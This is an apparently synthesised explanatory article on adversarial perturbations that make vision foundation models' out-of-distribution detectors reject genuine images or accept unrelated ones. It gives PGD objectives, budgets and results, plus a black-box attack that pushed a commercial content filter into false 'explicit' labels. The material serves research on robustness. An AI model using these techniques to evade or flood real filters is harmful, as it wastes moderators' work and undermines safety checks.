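# Adversarial attacks on out-of-distribution detectors in open-world vision models

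## Why does a fixed-label task need an out-of-distribution detector?

An out-of-distribution detector is the part of an image-recognition system that decides whether a picture belongs to any of the categories the system can name. It gives each picture a score, and the system labels pictures that score above a threshold and rejects the rest. An adversarial attack on the detector is a small, deliberate change to a picture that reverses this decision. The change can lower the score of a picture that belongs to the task so that the system rejects it, or raise the score of an unrelated picture so that the system labels it.

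These detectors matter more now that foundation models have become a common starting point for image recognition. A foundation model is a large model that its developer pretrains on broad data and that other people reuse for many tasks. Two well-known examples in vision are CLIP (OpenAI, 2021) and DINOv2 (Meta, 2023). Each converts an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that images with similar content get similar embeddings. Neither has a fixed set of answers, but many practical tasks do, such as identifying pet breeds or aircraft types. Researchers call these closed-set tasks.

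### One backbone, three kinds of classifier

*Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) illustrates the problem with a task of four labels: airplanes, trains, dogs and cats. A user can solve this task with a foundation model without changing the model's weights. The pretrained encoder serves as a frozen backbone, and the user only has to divide the embedding space among the four labels.

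CLIP can do this without example photographs, which is called zero-shot classification. It has one encoder for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and its caption get embeddings that point in similar directions. The user writes a sentence for each label ("this is a photo of a dog"), embeds the four sentences and stores the results. A new photograph gets the label whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with it, meaning the smallest angle between their embeddings.

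DINOv2 has no text encoder, so the user needs some labelled photographs. One option is a linear probe, a single layer (usually logistic regression) trained on the labelled embeddings to weight each number in an embedding for each label. Another is nearest neighbours, which finds the stored embeddings closest to the new one and takes a vote among their labels. Inkawhich and colleagues tried both methods on CLIP, DINOv2 and SWAG, a third pretrained model.

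All these classifiers choose one of their listed labels even when none is correct. Given a photograph of a bicycle, they return airplane, train, dog or cat, because one of the four always has the highest similarity or the most votes. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) give the example of a tree that CLIP labels as a bird in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. Softmax, the usual way to convert raw scores to probabilities, hides the error because it produces positive numbers that add up to one over the listed labels. The bicycle's four probabilities therefore sum to 100%, just as a dog's do.

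The bicycle is out-of-distribution (OOD) and the dog is in-distribution (ID). Ming and colleagues define both terms relative to the task: an image is ID if it belongs to one of the task's labels and OOD if it belongs to none, regardless of what was in the backbone's pretraining data. The bicycle is therefore OOD even though CLIP's pretraining data certainly included bicycles. *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes the downstream task's labels from the content of the pretraining data. If a user adds "bicycles" to the list of labels, the same photograph becomes ID without any change to the model.

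There is good evidence that the backbone often recognises what the detector has to reject. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The main object in each photograph belongs to none of the 1,000. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". They set a threshold that kept 95% of the genuine images and counted how many of the 655 outsiders it also let through. With SigLIP2-g, a recent successor to CLIP, 71.8% got through when the scoring used only the 1,000 official names. Adding the outsiders' true names as competing candidates reduced the figure to 6.0%. For OpenAI's older CLIP ViT-L/14, it fell from 84.0% to 21.5%. The embeddings already held most of the information needed to reject the outsiders, but scoring against the fixed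 list did not use it.

In practice, nobody can supply those true names, because an outsider is by definition not on anyone's list. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a closed-set system on an open-world backbone has to allow for an answer of "other". They picture the embedding space as four islands, one around each label, in a large grey region too far from all of them for any label to be reasonable. The detector sets the boundary between the islands and the grey region. Many systems lack a detector, and Rozumnyi and colleagues note that users deploy CLIP and SigLIP 2 with no mechanism for recognising inputs outside the label list.

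### Turning an embedding into a score

The oldest common detector score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a classifier gives its predicted label, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published as a baseline in 2017. For a linear probe, it comes from the probe's softmax. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the counterpart is the share of neighbours that have the predicted label. Using MSP as a detector assumes that the classifier will be less confident about an object outside its label set, such as a bicycle, than about one inside it, such as a dog.

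Ming and colleagues carried the idea over to zero-shot CLIP and called it maximum concept matching, MCM. Write sᵢ for the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence for label i. Then

MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the task's labels and τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the formula exaggerates differences. Ming and colleagues use τ = 1 unless they state otherwise.

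A photograph of a dog might have similarities of 0.28 to the dog label, 0.21 to cat, 0.20 to train and 0.19 to airplane. At temperature τ = 1, the four exponentials are 1.323, 1.234, 1.221 and 1.209, which add up to 4.987, so the score is 1.323/4.987, or about 0.265. At τ = 0.01, dividing by τ turns the dog label's lead of 0.07 over cat into a lead of 7, and the score rises to about 0.999. A photograph equally similar to all four label sentences scores 0.25 at either temperature.

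Only the order of the scores matters, so a score of 0.265 can be useful even when the floor is 0.25. On a task with 100 labels, where the floor is 0.01, Ming and colleagues' threshold is about 0.011. The order can change with the temperature. Suppose one photograph shows a dog and a cat together, with similarities of 0.28, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.19, while an outsider has a weak best match, with similarities of 0.24, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19. At τ = 0.01 the outsider scores much higher, 0.93 against 0.50, because a low temperature gives a high score to a clear lead over the second-best match. At τ = 1 the genuine image scores higher, 0.261 against 0.258.

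De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, worked out what MCM measures at high temperature. For K labels it is very nearly

1/K + (highest similarity − average similarity) / (Kτ)

In the dog example, the average is 0.22 and the gap is 0.06, so the formula gives 0.25 + 0.015 = 0.265. The gap is the only thing about the image that affects the score. If all four similarities were 0.10 lower, the picture would match every label much worse, but the score would be the same. Whether this matters depends on the task. With 200 bird species as the labels, De la Jara and colleagues found that MCM let through about 23% of outsiders at the usual threshold, while the plain highest similarity let through about 2%. On ImageNet-1k, Ming and colleagues found that MCM did better, letting through 42.7% compared with 69.1% for the plain similarity.

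The Mahalanobis distance dispenses with text and probabilities. From a set of ID photographs the user computes an average embedding μₖ for each label k and one covariance matrix C, which records how embeddings typically scatter around their averages. The squared distance of a new embedding z from label k is

dₖ² = (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where ID images hardly vary. The detector takes the smallest distance over all labels and rejects the image if that distance is too large. Its record is erratic. On CLIP embeddings, De la Jara and colleagues saw it let through 96.6% of outsiders when the task was ImageNet-1k and 0.2% when the task was handwritten digits. Rozumnyi and colleagues, who worked with classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, found some member of the Mahalanobis family to be the best of 21 detectors for six of eight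 backbones, each time in a version that first scales all embeddings to the same length. (A further variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background term.)

A more accurate classifier is not always a better detector. Ming and colleagues trained a linear probe on the embeddings of a large CLIP model, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-1k from 73.3% to 84.1%. But MSP on that probe let through 53.7% of outsiders, compared with 38.2% for zero-shot MCM. They attribute this to the probe's training, which pushes the winning label's score far above the others, even for outsiders. The problem lay in MSP rather than the probe, because the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the probe's raw outputs, let through only 29.4%.

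### The threshold and the error rates

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold, conventionally the value that 95% of clean ID images exceed. Picking it this way requires no OOD images, which helps because the user seldom knows in advance what OOD images will appear. The detector therefore rejects one in twenty clean ID images even when nobody is attacking it.

FPR95, the false positive rate at that threshold, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts. If 10 out of 100 bicycle images score above the threshold, FPR95 is 10%. A lower FPR95 is better for the defender. The shares of outsiders "let through" in the results above are all FPR95 figures.

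FNR95 is the share of attacked images from the task's own classes that fall below the same threshold, so a high value means a successful attack. The baseline is 5% because 5% of the clean images from these classes already fall below the threshold.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of another. When ID images are compared with OOD images, 100% means that every ID image scores higher than every OOD image, and 50% means that the score separates them no better than chance. A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. If a modest number of ID images have low scores, the threshold has to drop to keep 95% of all ID images, and the detector then accepts many OOD images that score below most ID images.

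### How well the detectors work on clean images

Inkawhich and colleagues first measured MCM on unaltered images, using eight public CLIP models and four tasks: OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds), Food101 (dishes), and two subsets of ImageNet with 20 and 100 categories. The out-of-distribution images came from iNaturalist (mostly plants here), the scene collections Places and SUN, and Textures. The results for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, at the time the most downloaded zero-shot image classifier on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, are typical.

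| Task | Accuracy on ID images | AUROC, lowest to highest | FPR95 iNaturalist | FPR95 Places | FPR95 SUN | FPR95 Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 93.0% | 98.2–99.8% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Food101 | 91.3% | 99.0–99.7% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-20 | 91.4% | 99.1–99.7% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.1% | 91.2–96.2% | 25.0% | 40.5% | 45.4% | 51.4% |

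On OxfordPets, all eight models reached an AUROC above 98% against every source of out-of-distribution images. But on ImageNet-100, even with an AUROC of 91.2% against Textures, more than half of the texture images passed as in-distribution.

The length of the label list is part of the reason. With a smaller CLIP model, Ming and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 0.3% for 10 ImageNet categories, 2.6% for 20, 32.6% for 100 and 42.7% for all 1,000. But the same model had an FPR95 below 0.1% on Stanford-Cars, which has nearly 200 labels. Cars resemble one another and do not resemble plants or landscapes, whereas a hundred assorted ImageNet categories are so varied that a random out-of-distribution image is likely to resemble one of them. A narrow task seems easier to guard than a broad one, at least against images this different from its own categories.

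Several later detectors improve on MCM by adding competing text to the denominator. Lee, Cao and colleagues add neutral phrases, about as many as there are labels. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most influential method, NegLabel, which adds thousands of words that are remote in meaning from the task's labels. Its score is the task labels' share of the image's total exponentiated similarity. If the bicycle image from earlier has similarities of 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19 to the four labels, the winning label still gets a probability of 0.64 at τ = 0.01. Adding the single word "bicycle", with a similarity of 0.28, reduces the four labels' combined share to about 0.004.

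In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an average FPR95 of 43.9% for MCM, 25.4% for NegLabel and 22.4% for their own method on the standard ImageNet-1k test with CLIP ViT-B/16. Their method assumes that some of the added words are related to the task and subtracts an estimate of what those words contribute. NegLabel's gain over MCM varies by dataset. It cuts FPR95 from 32.2% to 1.9% on iNaturalist but only from 58.5% to 43.6% on Textures, presumably because no obvious noun matches a close-up of a woven or cracked surface.

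A different approach, *GL-MCM* (2023), extends MCM with CLIP's local features, which describe patches of the image. In the comparison in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026), GL-MCM lowers the average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k from 42.8% to 35.5% and barely changes AUROC, which is 90.8%.

Such gains may not carry over fully to other tasks. De la Jara and colleagues ran seven detectors on 17 ID datasets with CLIP, and each detector exceeded 80% FPR95 on at least one dataset. NegLabel beat MCM by 13.1 points on ImageNet but lost to it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. NegLabel's word list hardly adapts to the task, since the lists it selected for other tasks overlapped by about 90% with the one for ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues propose accepting an image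 only if the original score, the absolute strength of the best match, and how far that match stands out all look normal. This cut MCM's average FPR95 over five tasks from 42.6% to 30.5%.

Near misses remain hard to detect. On the 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs, Rozumnyi and colleagues found no usable combination of model and detector with an FPR95 below 51%. The best results came from using 20 close relatives of each label, suggested by a language model, as the competing words. A linear probe on DINOv2 did no better than 68.7% with any of 21 detectors, and one on its much larger successor, DINOv3, did no better than 64.4%. Detectors' performance before any attack therefore ranges from excellent, on narrow tasks where unfamiliar images look very different from the known classes, to poor, on near misses.

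### Small changes with a direction

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values, computed to alter a model's output. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker's budget, ε, is the most that any value may change. At ε = 8/255, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Inkawhich and colleagues use 16/255 by default and also test smaller budgets.

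When Inkawhich and colleagues added uniform random noise at ε = 16/255 as a control, they saw only a very small effect on the detector. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) likewise found CLIP-style detectors resilient to common image noise, though highly sensitive to the wording of the label sentences. Changes of the same size have a much larger effect when an attacker chooses the direction of each one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and random shifts in them largely cancel out, while shifts that all push the embedding the same way add up.

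Projected gradient descent, PGD, is the standard way to find such shifts. The attacker first chooses a quantity L to increase, for example the distance between the image's present embedding and its original one. The gradient of L shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would help. PGD moves all the values one small step α in the helpful direction, resets any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the permitted range, and repeats:

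xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here Clip stands for the resetting, which also keeps every value between 0 and 255. A few dozen rounds are often enough.

In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the gradient on the target model itself, so they must have that model or have guessed it correctly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses the resulting image against another, hoping that both react similarly.

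An ID→OOD attack takes an image that belongs to the task, such as a photograph of a dog, and moves its embedding away from its original position until the detector rejects it. The system then discards the photograph without raising an alarm. An OOD→ID attack takes an image outside the task and moves its embedding towards one of the labels until the detector accepts it. The classifier then confidently gives the image a wrong label, such as "dog".

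AUROC has a different meaning for each type of attack. For ID→OOD attacks, Inkawhich and colleagues compare clean ID images with attacked ones. A value near 100% means the attack succeeded, because nearly all the attacked images score below the clean ones. For OOD→ID attacks, they compare clean ID images with attacked OOD images, and the attacker wants a low value. A value below 50% means the attacked OOD images tend to look more typical of the task than the clean ID images do.

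## How can an attacker get an image that belongs to the task rejected?

MSP, MCM and the Mahalanobis distance are different scores, but each depends on the picture only through its embedding. An attacker who can move the embedding can therefore disturb all of them without knowing which one the system uses. Inkawhich and colleagues built their ID→OOD attack on this in 2023. They call it Away From Start, and it looks for the perturbation δ that solves

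minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ), with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here x is the original image, f is the image encoder and cos is the cosine similarity. The attack computes the original image's embedding once, then uses PGD to turn the altered image's embedding as far from it as the perturbation budget allows.

### What the attacker has to know

The Away From Start objective uses only an image and an encoder, so the attacker needs no training images or classifier head. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests CLIP with the more usual label-based attack, which increases the classifier's error on the correct label. That attacker needs the sentence for every label in the task and has to know which label is correct. For CLIP, Inkawhich and colleagues take the encoder's output before the final projection into the space shared with text, so their attack doesn't use the text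 encoder. The same attack therefore works on image-only models such as DINOv2.

The attacker still needs an encoder whose gradients they can compute and a chance to alter the image before it reaches the system.

An attack that ignores the classifier can be nearly as effective as one aimed at it. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same objective on a small DINOv2 model with a trained classifier on top. The classifier was right on 96.3% of unaltered photographs, and an attack aimed directly at it reduced this to 0.0%. With no knowledge of the classifier, moving the embedding of the whole image reduced accuracy to 7.9%, and moving the embeddings of the image's patches reduced it to 0.1%. An attack designed for a different task, outlining the objects in the picture, reduced it to 40.6%. All these attacks changed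 the pixel values by about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale (root mean square).

### Getting off the starting point

A plain gradient search cannot get started on this objective. The cosine between an embedding and itself is 1, the highest possible value, so the unaltered image is at a maximum. For an altered embedding u and the original embedding v, the gradient with respect to u is

(1/|u|) · ( v/|v| − cos(u, v) · u/|u| )

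When u equals v, the two terms in the bracket cancel and the gradient is zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, and the sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't change the image.

One remedy is to start from a slightly randomised image. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) does this with a small random vector, in an attack that compares a classifier's output on the altered image with its output on the original. Inkawhich and colleagues mention no random start, but at each step their attack has a 50% chance of first resizing the image to a random size between 170 and 224 pixels. Resizing slightly changes the embedding, which brings the cosine below 1 and gives the search a slope to follow. On average, the search loses only about one of its 20 steps before the first resize.

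The resizing is mainly meant to produce perturbations that do not depend on exact pixel alignment. Pulfer and colleagues' published algorithm has no resizing step, and they report that their altered images lose their adversarial effect when resized or flipped.

Their algorithm works even though it also starts from the unaltered image. Rounding error may explain this. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), a small network trains to imitate an exact copy of itself. The true gradient is zero, but with the standard loss functions the network drifted away from the copy in all 2,160 runs. At ordinary 32-bit precision, the spurious gradient was about 0.00000005 in size. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would turn even an error that small into a full step in an arbitrary direction, which would work as well as a random start.

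### Why moving away usually leads to rejection

Moving an image's embedding away from its starting point does not guarantee that the image will be rejected. For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, so that each is a direction on a circle, and that one class lies at 0° and another at 60°. An image at 10° that belongs to the first class has a cosine of 0.98 with that class and 0.64 with the other.

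If the attack turns the embedding to −80°, its cosines with the two classes fall to 0.17 and −0.77, so a detector that uses the highest similarity rejects the image. If the attack instead turns the embedding to 70°, its cosine with the wrong class is 0.98, as high as its cosine with the right class was before the attack. The system then accepts the image and confidently gives it the wrong label.

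MCM would accept the image in both places, because on this circle turning the embedding in either direction increases the best match's lead. At τ = 1, the score rises from 0.58 for the original image to 0.72 at −80° and 0.66 at 70°.

The attacker has a better option in three dimensions. If the embedding tilts 80° out of the plane containing the two classes, both cosines shrink by the same factor, to 0.17 and 0.11. The gap between them almost disappears, and MCM drops to 0.51, just above its minimum of 0.50.

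Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, while the 37 pet breeds in OxfordPets can span at most 37 of them. Moving an image's embedding away from its starting point therefore weakens its match with all the labels together in most directions. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given label. PGD does not choose its direction at random, but the Away From Start objective does not steer it towards another label.

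The attacker has to move the image's embedding a fair distance, because a small shift changes the image's similarities to texts only slightly. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduces a method for retraining CLIP's encoder, proves this for shifts caused by retraining, and the same geometry applies to shifts caused by a perturbation.

The attacker does not need to move the embedding as far as possible. The objective is lowest when the embedding points opposite to its original direction, but in the two-dimensional example that direction (190°) makes the wrong class the best match and returns MCM to 0.58. Pulfer and colleagues' measurements on DINOv2 suggest that turning the embedding by a right angle is enough. When they attacked the model's next-to-last layer, the final embedding had a cosine of about 0 with the original, and accuracy fell to 6.2%. Attacking the last layer lowered the cosine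 to −0.8 but left accuracy slightly higher, at 7.5%.

Pulfer and colleagues also subtract the average embedding before computing any cosine. Embeddings from foundation models are not centred on zero, so even unrelated images share a component that distorts their cosines. Subtracting the average made the attack slightly stronger on each of four models, lowering the remaining accuracy by 0.2 to 3 percentage points.

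An attacker could also maximise the distance between the embeddings instead of minimising their cosine similarity. *Sim-CLIP* (2024), another retraining method, uses cosine similarity on the grounds that distances are misleading in high dimensions, where an image can be almost as far from its own attacked version as from an image of an unrelated class. But when all embeddings have the same length, the two measures rank images identically. For length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

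### White-box results at the full budget

Inkawhich and colleagues ran the attack on the same eight CLIP models and four tasks as in their clean tests, with MCM as the detector. They altered every ID image in each test set, using ε = 16/255 and 20 steps. Six of the models are vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a grid of patches. The researchers used each ViT in turn as the white-box model. They used the other two models, which have a convolutional design called ConvNeXt, only as targets for attacks built on other models. The table shows the white-box results for ViT-H/14, a large model from the non-profit group LAION, and the range of FNR95 across all six ViTs.

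| Task | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC | FNR95 | FNR95, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 92.0% | 0.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 69.3–98.7% |
| Food101 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 76.9–98.9% |
| ImageNet-20 | 92.3% | 2.7% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 94.0–99.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 91.2% | 1.3% | 97.4% | 85.3% | 50.4–85.3% |

On OxfordPets, the detector rejected 98.7% of the attacked images, compared with 5% of unaltered ones. The accuracy column shows how often the classifier's top label is correct, whether or not the detector rejects the image. Accuracy on attacked images is 0.2%, well below the 2.7% expected from random guessing among 37 breeds, because the attack pushes each image away from its correct breed. A system without a detector would therefore assign the wrong breed to almost every attacked image.

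Some attacked images, like the one at 70°, pass the detector with a wrong label. With LAION's smaller ViT-B/32, accuracy on OxfordPets fell to 1.0%, but the detector rejected only 69.3% of the attacked images. At least 29.7% of the attacked images therefore passed with a wrong breed.

Rejection became more common as the LAION models got larger, with an FNR95 on OxfordPets of 69.3% for ViT-B/32, 96.5% for ViT-L/14 and 98.7% for ViT-H/14. One possible reason is that larger models have longer embeddings, which leave more room to move an image away from every label at once. Pulfer and colleagues, who measured lost accuracy rather than rejection, found that their attack did more damage to smaller models, and they also suspect that the number of dimensions is the reason. Both results could hold if short embeddings make it easier to move an image to a wrong label and long ones make it easier to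 move it away from all labels, though neither study tested this.

The attack got the smallest share of images rejected on ImageNet-100, where 14.7% still passed the detector. The classifier labeled only 1.3% of the attacked images correctly, so nearly all the embeddings had moved away from their correct class, and nearly all the images that passed must have had a wrong label. The most likely cause of the incomplete rejection is the long label list, which also made unaltered images from outside the task harder to reject. On ImageNet-20, which contains the same kind of photograph, the detector rejected 99.3% of the attacked images.

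With OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the detector rejected 62.7% of the attacked ImageNet-100 images, but only about half of the unaltered textures and SUN scenes, which do not belong to the task. The attack's shortfall on ImageNet-100 is therefore due at least as much to the detector rejecting too few images in general as to the attack being weak.

### Smaller budgets

Most later experiments use smaller budgets than 16/255, commonly between 1/255 and 8/255. Inkawhich and colleagues repeated the OxfordPets test with smaller budgets. They built the perturbations on ViT-H/14 and ViT-B/32 together, then measured the effect on ViT-H/14 and two other models. About half the budget was often enough to damage ViT-H/14 as much as the full 16/255 damaged the other two. At 8/255 the effect on all three was still severe, far greater than that of random noise at twice the strength.

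Newer attacks use smaller perturbations. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a label-free attack that maximises the change in CLIP's image embedding. At ε = 4/255, it reduced ViT-B/16's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 0.1%. Gaussian noise of the same size barely changed the embeddings. Pulfer and colleagues' version of the attack reduced CLIP's accuracy from 55.95% to 0.03% on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images for the same categories.

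An attacker who knows the labels can succeed with an even smaller perturbation. With the label-based attack at 1/255, Nie and colleagues reduced accuracy on OxfordPets from 88.9% to about zero, and Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 1.0% over 16 datasets.

These newer figures measure accuracy, and an attacker may need a larger budget to get an image rejected than to get it mislabelled. Inkawhich and colleagues' plots of the embeddings suggest this. At 4/255, the attacked ImageNet-20 images still lay among the clean ones. An image there can easily be mislabelled, but the detector is unlikely to reject it. At 8/255, the attacked images were completely separate from the clean ones.

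### Where the attacked embeddings end up

Inkawhich and colleagues made these plots with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. They used ViT-H/14 as the white-box model. Once the budget was large enough, the attacked images merged from twenty groups, one for each category, into a single cluster that was separate from the clean images and practically indistinguishable from the real outsiders. The same images' embeddings in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which the attack had not used, separated in the same way only at 16/255.

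The single cluster is a little surprising, because the attack moves each image away from a different starting point, with no set destination. It could also be an artefact, since t-SNE does not preserve large distances. But Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, found a similar concentration by measuring distances in the embedding space itself. They attacked other image classifiers, mostly at 8/255, and then embedded the altered images with CLIP. The average embedding shifted steadily as the budget grew. Distance from the expected endpoint of that shift separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 89.2% for PGD, but only about 66% for two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The cluster therefore seems to be partly real, at least for attacks that use their whole budget.

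One likely explanation is that CLIP encodes the perturbation as a visible feature of the image. Krakover and colleagues could identify attacked images by their similarity to sentences such as "An image with unnatural texture". Nie and colleagues found that attacks on CLIP depend on fine detail. Perturbations confined to coarse, slowly varying patterns needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as fine patterns did at 2/255. If most perturbations add a similar fine texture, they will shift the embeddings in the same direction regardless of what the photographs show.

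An attacked embedding is also less stable than a clean one. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) cropped, blurred, compressed and otherwise transformed each image and tracked its CLIP embedding. The embeddings of a clean image scattered around the original, while those of an attacked image mostly shifted in one direction. Liu and colleagues suspect that this direction leads back towards the correct class, because the transformations partly destroy the pattern that displaces the embedding. Their attacks were label-based, so the result may not hold exactly for Away From Start.

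To put the attacked embeddings into words, Inkawhich and colleagues used CLIP-Interrogator, a program that searches for a text prompt that matches an image's embedding. Some images changed meaning entirely. A red salamander became a "painting of a cat", and a train became a "bunch of luggage". More often, the subject stayed roughly the same and the style changed. The program described a hamburger and pizzas as "fractals", a sailboat as a painting and a salad as "glitchy". Other descriptions only became vaguer, such as a strawberry cake that became "a plate of food on a table". These few examples do not show how common each outcome is.

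Pulfer and colleagues saw the same mixture when they attacked the image encoder of PaliGemma, a Google model that writes captions. After the attack, the model captioned an image of three dogs sniffing the ground near a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse, and an image of two black swans on a pond as "some objects on the surface".

An image can be rejected just because its embedding is vague. "A plate of food" fits nearly all the dishes in Food101 about equally well, so no label scores much higher than the rest and MCM is low, even though the description is correct. As Inkawhich and colleagues point out, lowering the threshold to keep such images would make the detector accept wrong ones too. If an attacked hamburger has the embedding of a generic sandwich, a detector lenient enough to accept it as a hamburger will also accept other sandwiches as hamburgers.

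## How can an attacker get an image that does not belong accepted?

To get an unrelated image accepted, an attacker has to move its embedding near one of the task's labels, whereas moving a photograph's embedding in almost any direction can get it rejected.

### Confident mistakes pass the detector

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, gave the name "OOD adversarial examples" to unrelated images that an attacker alters in this way. The attacker takes an image x from outside the task, chooses a label T, and looks for a perturbation δ such that

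c(x + δ) = T, with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here c is the complete classifier, including its final layer. Sehwag and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives T. Lowering this loss pushes that probability toward 1. The detectors they tested reject images on which the classifier has low confidence, so an attacker who makes the classifier confident in T also gets the image past the detector, without having to target the detector itself.

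The tests used two detectors from 2018 and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. ODIN refines MSP by using a temperature of 1,000 and first altering every image slightly to increase confidence, which rises more for ID images than for OOD ones. The other detector, a confidence-calibrated classifier, is trained to spread its probabilities evenly over the labels for synthetic images from the edge of the training data. The table shows FPR95, the share of attacked images that each detector accepted.

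| Starting images | ODIN, ε = 8/255 | ODIN, ε = 16/255 | Calibrated, ε = 8/255 | Calibrated, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 (everyday photographs) | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Before the attack, ODIN rejected more than 78% of the images from each source. The attack raised the confidence-calibrated classifier's acceptance rate for VOC12 photographs from 11.7% to about 47%.

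There is only weak evidence that the calibrated classifier is more robust. Its FPR95 stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, but they suspect that its gradients give PGD little useful information. If so, an attack that works without gradients might do better. The two detectors also ran on different networks, so the difference between them may not come from the detection method alone.

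Noise was a poor starting point for attacks against ODIN on this DenseNet, but nearly all the attacked noise images passed on a Wide ResNet. Noise was also the best starting point against a Wide ResNet with adversarial training. At ε = 8/255, attacks reached the chosen label 87.9% of the time when they started from noise, compared with 22.9% when they started from CIFAR-10's own photographs.

### A commercial content filter

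Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's content moderation service, which classified images as safe, suggestive, explicit, gore or drugs. The service returned a confidence for each category but no gradients, so they estimated the gradients by slightly changing groups of pixels and measuring how the confidences changed.

The attack started with ten handwritten digits, ten pictures of clothing and ten noise images, all of which the service first labelled safe. It pushed all 30 into each of the other four categories, with an average of 3,000 queries and a mean confidence of 0.7. In one example, at ε = 16/255, the service went from 96% confidence in "safe" to 90% in "explicit".

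The sample is small, and the test measured the service's labels rather than a separate OOD detector. But it shows how an attacker could use images that no person would mistake for the target category. An attacker with many fake accounts could upload thousands of harmless pictures that the filter flags as explicit, and human moderators would have to review them. This would waste the moderators' time, even though they would see at once that each picture is harmless.

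In a physical version of the attack, the researchers printed custom signs, and a traffic-sign recogniser classified them 95.2% of the time as the traffic sign the researchers had chosen.

### An attack that needs one class name

The 2019 attack on ODIN used the gradients of a classifier trained for the task. CLIP makes the attacker's work easier, because anyone can compute the embedding of a label from its name. Inkawhich and colleagues built their OOD→ID attack on this in 2023. They call it Towards Target + Away From Start, and it looks for the perturbation that solves

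maximise cos( g(x + δ), t ) − λ · cos( g(x + δ), g(x) )

Here g is CLIP's image encoder, this time including the final projection into the space shared with text. The vector t is the embedding of a sentence like "this is a photo of a beagle", and x is an image of random noise. The first term moves the altered image's embedding towards t. The second is the Away From Start term from the ID→OOD attack, and λ = 0.25 gives it a quarter of the first term's weight.

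Suppose the noise image starts with a similarity of 0.15 to the beagle sentence. Its similarity to itself is 1, so the objective starts at 0.15 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.10. If the attack raises the similarity to the sentence to 0.50 and lowers the similarity to the original noise image to 0.30, the objective becomes 0.50 − 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.425. Two thirds of the increase comes from the greater similarity to the sentence.

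Inkawhich and colleagues say that the second term is unnecessary in principle but helps the images fool models other than the one used to build them. Away From Start, used alone, has a gradient of zero at the unaltered image. The first term solves this problem because a noise image can still be made to match "beagle" more closely, which gives the search a gradient to follow from the first step.

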